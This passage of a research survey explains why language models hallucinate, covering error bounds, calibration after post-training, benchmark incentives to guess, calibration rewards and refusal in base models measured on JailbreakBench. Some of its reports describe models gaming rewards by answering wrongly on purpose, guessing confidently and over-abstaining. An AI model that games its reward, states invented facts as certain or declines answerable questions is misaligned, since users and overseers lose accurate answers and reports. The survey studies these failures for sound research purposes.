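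A language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the classification task ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

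$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements it accepts and their actual share of the text. It measures miscalibration, and the rescaling argument above explains why pretraining keeps it small. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every false statement that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The model's total probability for these statements is therefore at least as large as their share of all false statements, which is the error rate on tails.
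2. The error rate on heads is the share of the training text that the model rejects. Apart from a difference of at most $\delta$, this equals the probability the model gives to everything it rejects. Rejected valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of it, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest belongs to false statements.
3. The two error rates add up to $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, because heads and tails each make up half of the task. The probabilities in the first two steps belong to different false statements, so together they are at most $\text{err}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

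If we leave out "I don't know", the model that knows nothing about Kalai's birthday has one valid date and 364 false ones to choose from. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is therefore right about every false date and wrong about every valid one, and since each kind makes up half the test cases, its classification error is one half. The lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

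The bound has to allow for models that never output a false statement. Horokh and Rizzo check it on several of them. The table uses similar cases and assumes that false statements far outnumber valid ones.

| Model | Rate of false statements | Twice the classification error | Miscalibration δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses each date equally often | 99.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Matches the text distribution perfectly | 0 | About 0 | 0 |
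| Always writes "I don't know" | 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Repeats only the true statements it has seen | 0 | The share of true statements it hasn't seen | The same share |

The perfect model would need far more training text than exists. The other two error-free models have a large δ because they fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the text.

The link to classification also helps explain which errors to expect. Spelling follows learnable patterns, so a good model rarely gets it wrong. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the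 one D. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text, because birthdays follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into a number using the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The rate is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

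Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model must assign roughly that much probability to statements about these people, but nothing in its training data distinguishes their true birthdays from false ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors mainly concern the people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how common such missing birthdays are.

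The exact result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. For the 100 million birthdays, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, minus δ. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate it would be under 8%, so the round figure of 20% describes very large corpora.

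The theorem rests on quite restrictive assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has a single correct answer and one way of writing it, although the text may also contain "I don't know".
- The correct answers are random and independent, so one person's birthday gives no hint about another's.
- Users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training text does.

Relaxing some of these assumptions should make matters worse, because real corpora contain errors and users ask about things the corpus hardly covers. But many facts follow patterns, and a model that has learned a pattern can answer questions it has never seen.

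*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), linked errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. It did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. The paper also describes a simple algorithm that memorises its training facts and otherwise guesses among the unseen ones. The algorithm is calibrated and errs at close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general.

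*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that developers could estimate a well-calibrated model's error rate from simple counts in its training data. The direct evidence comes from n-gram models, which are much simpler than large language models and predict each word from the few words before it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that as the share of facts seen only once went from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It could stay below the share of facts seen only once because miscalibration rose too. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, miscalibration increased and the rate of false statements fell, in some cases by half. The bound predicts this trade-off, though it's unclear how closely large models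 follow it.

The account explains invented references less well. Kalai and Vempala note that titles of books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, so their argument gives no statistical reason for pretrained models to make them up. It also gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic.

### Why the errors are inevitable only for base models

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models must hallucinate only if they are trained to match their text. They reject the common claim that all language models must do so, and their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Their bound implies that such a program must be badly miscalibrated, and it is, because it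 says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text.

Filling the training text with admissions of ignorance wouldn't be enough to change this. The theorem allows for any proportion of "I don't know" in the text, and a model that fits the text reproduces that proportion without learning to connect the phrase with gaps in its own knowledge.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, states that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This calibration refers to δ in the paper's bound, which compares a model's output with the training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact has a large δ, but the answers it gives with 70% confidence can still be right 70% of the time.

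### Objections to the bound

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, doubt that calibration is the real cause of these falsehoods. They show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce falsehoods, calibrated or not. If at most $K$ statements are true, $|U|$ statements are missing from the corpus, and all the missing ones are equally likely to be true, then each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. On average, at least a fraction $1-K/|U|$ of what the model writes beyond its training data is therefore false. For example, if 10% of its output is new and one in 365 missing statements is true, about 9.97% of its output is false, however large the corpus is.

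On this view, calibration leads to errors because it forces a model to say new things, and a model that gives up calibration but still says new things gains nothing. This is a useful correction, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible. A model that can add, for example, will correctly produce sums that were never in its training data. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth beyond whether a statement can occur in the source text. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce errors while still letting it say new things. Their result allows for an assistant that states what it has learned and otherwise says "I don't know", since that phrase is not a new statement.

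Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a rival explanation based on limited memory. They remove the difficulty that Kalai and colleagues rely on by assuming that the training data are perfect, every claim outside the data is false, and the model may abstain. The model only has to recognise which claims it has seen. They prove that if memory is limited and facts are rare among plausible claims, the best strategy under the usual logarithmic loss is to give high confidence to all the facts and some false claims. Forgetting some facts or being unsure about everything would give a higher loss for the same memory.

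Avoiding such errors takes memory. In the simplest case, a memory that accepts every true claim and wrongly accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false ones needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. Halving the error rate takes one more bit per fact. A model can save memory by rejecting some true claims instead, but then it answers "I don't know" about some facts in its training data. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on made-up ID numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

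The two explanations are compatible, because Kalai and colleagues explain errors about facts missing from the training data, while Guo and Li explain errors that remain when no facts are missing. Limited memory might therefore account for some of the invented references. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to let the model look facts up so that it doesn't have to store them.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but objects that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. A model may also misread a document it has just retrieved, or fail to settle a conflict between the document and what it learned in training. In the summary prompt, for example, the user's paragraph contains all the facts, so an unfaithful summary can't be due to a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues also name several causes besides rare facts and agree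 that search doesn't solve the whole problem, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

Other researchers think Kalai and colleagues are wrong to limit the errors to base models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites proofs that no computer program can answer every possible question correctly. But a program that can't work out an answer can still abstain, as the database and calculator do. The paper also cites a proof by Kalavasis and colleagues that a model can reduce its errors below a certain level only by losing much of the variety in its output. This objection is stronger, because the database and calculator avoid errors in the same way, by covering very little. A useful assistant has to cover much more. It can avoid any particular false statement by abstaining, but it may not be able to avoid all of them and remain useful.

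### When the document calls for an answer

The bound concerns facts that a model has no way to know, but base models also fail to admit ignorance when they have enough information to recognise it. For example, when asked who will be president of Russia in 2080, the base version of Llama 3 names Sergei Ivanov, while the instruction-tuned version responds that it doesn't know.

The base model has enough information to infer that nobody can know who will be president in 2080. When a prompt asks it to predict the date on which its own training ended, it gives 30 June 2022, which is roughly right, and it could infer from this that 2080 is far in the future. If the prompt implies that the speaker is a system that never makes things up, the same model outputs "I don't know" for 2080 and still names a president for 2018. At temperature 1, it sometimes invents a name for 2080 anyway.

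As with the "Q:" and "A:" labels, the prompt changes the kind of document the model continues. A name is the likely continuation of a bare question, but an admission of ignorance becomes more probable when the prompt describes a careful speaker. The base model's failure to admit ignorance here is therefore not caused by a lack of knowledge.

The birthday prompt is harder to fix in this way. A model can predict from general knowledge that a careful speaker won't know who will be president in 2080, because nobody does. But some people know Kalai's birthday, and a careful speaker in a document might be one of them. To answer honestly, the model has to predict ignorance when its own memory fails, even if the speaker's might not. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments suggest that base models often have the necessary information, since many could learn to predict from the question alone how widely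 their own answers would vary. But pretraining does little to connect a wide spread of possible answers with the words "I don't know".

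## How post-training changes the admission of uncertainty

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, because developers can put such answers in the training examples or reward them. This works to some extent. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 admits that it doesn't know who will be president of Russia in 2080. But the usual post-training methods also make a model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right, and most tests give developers a reason to prefer models that guess.

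### Overconfidence after post-training

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after RL. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and RL made its calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues later compared three related Mistral models and found that the base model and the one trained with SFT alone were better calibrated than the one trained with both SFT and DPO.

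Researchers usually reduce such plots to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 45% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

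Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested whether a base model can still give reliable confidence estimates for answers from the overconfident instruct model trained from it. They had the instruct model answer factual questions and measured its confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of each answer. They then ran the same questions and answers through the base model and used its average probabilities instead. The answers are the same in both cases, so any change in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from the confidence alone.

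| Instruct model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base version | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Itself | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base version | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Itself | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base version | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

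On TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the base version's confidence removes most of the calibration error. A large error remains on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so base models are not always well calibrated. Some of the remaining error may come from averaging token probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.98 to the three tokens of an invented surname, the average is 0.71, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.19. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning.

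OLMo 2's developers published a version of the model from each stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 after SFT to 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after the final RL stage. Larger models were also poorly calibrated, but less so. The 72-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

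Post-training seems to obscure information about confidence without erasing it. Tan and colleagues trained a single linear map from the instruct model's last-layer activations to those of the base model, without using data on which answers were right. When they calculated confidence from the mapped activations, the ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.04 for Llama and 0.03 for OLMo 2, almost as low as with the full base model. The map worked about as well on sets of questions that were not used to train it. Temperature scaling, a common alternative that rescales a model's probabilities to fit answers marked right or wrong, had an ECE 0.09 higher on average when they applied it to a new set of questions. Both versions of BaseCal need part of the base model's parameters, so outsiders can't use them on closed models.

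Much of this overconfidence comes from the sharpening effect of RL. Suppose a model gives its top answer 60% probability on each of a group of questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If training raises the probability to 95% without changing the top answers, the ECE on these questions rises from 0 to 0.35, although accuracy stays at 60%. Reward models can make this worse, as Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that they tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not those responses are correct.

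### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format might also be responsible, since nearly everyone who measures an instruct model's calibration uses its chat template. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effects of training and the template by testing six open models on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the instruct versions without a chat template and 0.22 with one. Training therefore caused most of the increase, and the template added a little.

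They then showed each instruct model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The only difference between the two conditions was whether the answer stood in the assistant's turn or the user's. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own:

- by 16 percentage points on average, when the researchers read the confidence from the probability of the word "true"
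- by 18 points when the model stated a percentage
- by 27 points when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

Sycophantic models would do the reverse and state more confidence in an answer the user proposed. The size of the effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B the stated confidences differed by less than 3 points.

This suggests an easy remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. This lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the confidence measure. However, the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would have lowered the ECE. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it prefers, which is right much more often, so the benefit may be smaller.

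### Why guessing wins

If only right answers earn a point, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even for a model with perfect confidence estimates. A model whose best answer is right with probability $p$ can expect $p$ points for answering and none for abstaining, so it should guess even when $p$ is small, as it is for a birthday the model doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions may still lead it to score an admission of ignorance below a fair reply that contains invented facts.

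Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table below rescore their results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. It falls far behind if each error loses a point. Neither model was told about the penalty, so the rescoring measures their default behaviour, not how well they could adapt to different rules.

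To make abstention worthwhile below a chosen level of confidence $t$, the test has to deduct some number of points $c$ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

This is positive when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. Setting $c/(1+c)$ equal to $t$ and solving for $c$ gives a penalty of

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table applies this to a model that is 60% confident in its best answer.

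| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The first version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, from September 2025, misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. That penalty belongs to a threshold of two-thirds, and under it a model with 70% confidence would gain by answering.)

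Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions for each question should state the confidence threshold for answering. Without this, a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so no single model is best. If the threshold is stated, the same model can be best at every level by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. They call this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to express a probability, so behavioural calibration is easier to test in ordinary replies.

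Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing. The explanation is plausible, but benchmark scores influence training only through developers' choices, and developers can accept a lower score. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points lower than o4-mini on accuracy. Post-training also removes some falsehoods despite these incentives, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

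### Rewards for thresholds and stated confidence

The most direct way to train behavioural calibration is to turn the threshold rule into a reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and about 17,000 maths problems. Each prompt stated a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the reward applied the matching penalty.

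The model learned to abstain more, but how often it abstained hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and guessing is always best. It gave fewer wrong answers overall, but the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as the threshold rose. This is good evidence that a reward for abstention can teach a model to abstain more in general without teaching it when to abstain. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

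An alternative is to have the model state its confidence and let the user or the software decide whether that is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward for this purpose:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is now 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. Consider a model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. If it always states 100%, its reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, or 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. No other stated confidence gives a higher average. In general, stating the true probability $p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. A model can therefore still increase its expected reward by getting more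 answers right.

A logarithmic penalty also makes the true probability the best one to state, but it can reward deliberately wrong answers. With that penalty, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% scores 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. If it instead gives an answer certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it gets a higher score of 0. Answering wrongly on purpose raises the average score on any question the model would get right less than about 65% of the time.

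Damani and colleagues saw this happen on an artificial prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty having a maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

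Wu and colleagues showed that averaging the threshold rule over all thresholds also gives the Brier reward. They rescaled the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns $2t-1$, which leaves the break-even point at $t$. A model that states confidence $q$ answers when the threshold is at most $q$ and abstains when it is higher. Its average reward over thresholds from 0 to 1 is $2q-q^2$ if its answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, the same as in Damani and colleagues' formula. The model can therefore learn from every threshold at once instead of adapting to a new one in each prompt.

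Training with the Brier reward worked, unlike the explicit thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, training on correctness alone gave 36.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.56, measured with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE). With the Brier reward, accuracy was 39.5% and the calibration error was 0.18. On the easier AIME 2024, the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.03.

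Wu and colleagues then tested the same model on SimpleQA, although its training had covered only mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.46, compared with 0.82 for the original instruct model. They describe this as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31), although Grok 4's error was much lower. The model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so with an error of 0.46 it was still badly overconfident. Its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better than before, which suggests that some of the skill carries over from mathematics to facts.

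They also tried reading confidence from the critic, an extra network that PPO trains to predict the reward. This adds no work to PPO training and gave the lowest error on BeyondAIME, 0.06. It transferred much less well to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.67.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can estimate its chance of being right both before and after the reasoning. The early estimate can reflect only how often the model would solve this kind of problem, while the later one can take into account the solution it has written. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state both estimates. The reward compares the early estimate with the success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the later one with whether the attempt it follows was right.

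They compared this with other rewards, using the same starting model, training data and RL algorithm for each. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence does not help find errors.

| Reward | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | TriviaQA ECE | SimpleQA ECE |
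| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Before this training, the model's AUROC in mathematics was 0.64. Rewarding only correctness made the model slightly better at mathematics but lowered its AUROC to 0.50, which means its stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Both calibration rewards reversed this drop while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

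CALIBER's advantage over the simpler reward was smaller for a model with 30 billion parameters, where the ECE in mathematics was 0.022 with CALIBER and 0.029 with the simpler reward. Finlay and colleagues used the maths test results to choose which stage of each training run to report, so the scores on other subjects are more trustworthy. When they swapped the two targets, so that each estimate was trained on the other's target, the ECE was higher on all three question sets outside mathematics for both model sizes.

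ECE can be misleading without AUROC, because a model that is equally confident in every answer can still be well calibrated. Another reward that Finlay and colleagues tested came close to this, with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.51. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model only to reduce its calibration error brought the error almost to zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. Combining the calibration goal with ordinary fine-tuning after DPO worked much better and cut the ECE from 0.195 to 0.024.

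### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after RL has finished. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) gave a further round of SFT to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training had ended with RL. For maths and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, they used the probability of the chosen label.

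The SFT data included examples of both the tasks and this yes-or-no question. The cross-entropy loss rewards accurate probabilities, so training on the question should push the probability of "Yes" towards the share of answers that are right. Across seven tasks, the average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when trained on GSM8K's original worked solutions, but rose to 94.6% when trained on correct solutions it had written itself.

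According to the abstract, further training with GRPO and DPO on the same data "degraded confidence reliability", but the results are milder. The ECE fell to 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, to 0.79. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair confidence reliability than that RL damages it. The training also covered the same seven tasks as the test, so it is unclear how well the repair holds on unfamiliar questions.

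SFT doesn't automatically produce calibrated answers. OLMo 2 was overconfident on TriviaQA after SFT, before any preference training. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write the answers in its examples whether or not it knows the facts, whereas the yes-or-no examples teach it to respond based on whether its own answers are right.

Better confidence estimates can help a model decide when to look up information, as well as warn the user. Xie and colleagues (2026) let the model look up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its confidence was below a chosen cut-off. After SFT, looking up documents for 58% of the questions gave 95% of the improvement gained by doing so for all of them. With the original instruct model, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0% or 100%.

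### Higher abstention is not always better judgment

A rise in abstention can have several causes, as an experiment with images shows. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 900 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Before fine-tuning, the models declined 14 to 35% of them. They declined 88 to 95% after SFT on examples of such questions, and 84 to 94% after ORPO, a preference method similar in purpose to DPO.

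Many of the replies behind these excellent-looking figures were muddled. For the smallest model, up to a third of the replies after training both declined the question and tried to answer it. Instructing the untrained models to decline when the picture doesn't contain enough evidence also raised their abstention rate, by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving this instruction from before the question to after it, with the same picture and question, lowered the rate for two models and raised it for the third.

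The trained models did not decline everything. When Suresh and colleagues asked them to describe 176 pictures, they never refused, and their scores on a general test of image understanding hardly changed. But a request to describe a picture is easy to distinguish from the training examples. A harder test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one, as Son and colleagues did for their matched prompts, and count how often the model declined the answerable question.

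### How often released models guess

Developers rarely publish figures on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4.

The best current evidence on released models therefore comes from outside testers, who mostly measure how often a model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions to models in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions in its current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

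$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. By the same formula, the rates on SimpleQA were 99% (75/76) for o4-mini and 33% (26/78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The rate can change a lot between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy did not fall, so the newer model probably didn't lower its rate by withholding answers it would have got right. But when it failed to answer a question correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of declining.

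The guessing rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines one. Its guessing rate is 90%, because it answered 9 of the 10 questions it didn't get right, but only 9% of its answers are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a lower guessing rate of 33%, yet 26 of the 48 answers it gave per 100 questions were wrong. To judge how far to trust an answer, a user needs the share of answers that are wrong, which depends on both how much the model knows and how readily it declines when unsure.

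The rate also doesn't penalise excessive caution. A model that always declined would score a perfect 0%. If a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong and declines 25, its rate is 50%. If it then declines half of the questions it had answered correctly, the rate falls to 33%, although the model has only become less useful. Lucky guesses count as right answers, so the calculation excludes them. The rate also doesn't measure whether the model's stated confidence is accurate.

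For these reasons, the guessing rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions carry no penalty. A model scores zero when it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, so the scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

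The firm's main Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability, now also discourages guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and the share of missed questions that the model declined to answer counts for another 5%. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises the total on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

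## Refusing harmful requests and staying within authorised limits

A model has to judge what it knows before it can abstain well, and what its answer would help someone to do before it can refuse well. An agent also has to judge what the user has allowed. Pretraining gives a model more of this judgment than many researchers assumed, but it doesn't make the model act on it reliably.

### Refusal in base models

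Base models refuse some harmful requests, although the common assumption was that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public test JailbreakBench and generated responses by always taking the most likely next token. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

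A response counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals worded differently, which base models are especially likely to write. It can also count an admission of ignorance as a refusal if it begins with "I cannot". The researchers read some of the responses as a check. They warn against relying on the exact rates because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

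Every prompt presented the request as a user's turn and ended where an assistant's turn begins. LLaMA 1's prompts were framed only by the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", but even bare labels are evidence of what kind of document the model is continuing. One commenter on the post said that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The 48% therefore measures how often a base model predicts that an assistant would decline. The same model might well supply the harmful text if the prompt looked like a crime story.

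Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data are an obvious source of this prediction. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, and their refusals often read like a chat model's. After publication, commenters including Lawrence Chan questioned whether these were base models in the usual sense. Alibaba had included instruction data and model-written text in the pretraining data for the closely related Qwen2, and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

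LLaMA 1 is a better test because the web text it was trained on predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The evidence that the base and chat versions refuse by the same internal mechanism was also weaker for this pair than for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. In Qwen and Gemma, post-training seems to strengthen a mechanism that pretraining had already produced, whereas in LLaMA 1 it may have added a different one. The lack of chatbot text could explain the difference, but so could LLaMA 1's lower ability, since it sometimes just repeated the request.

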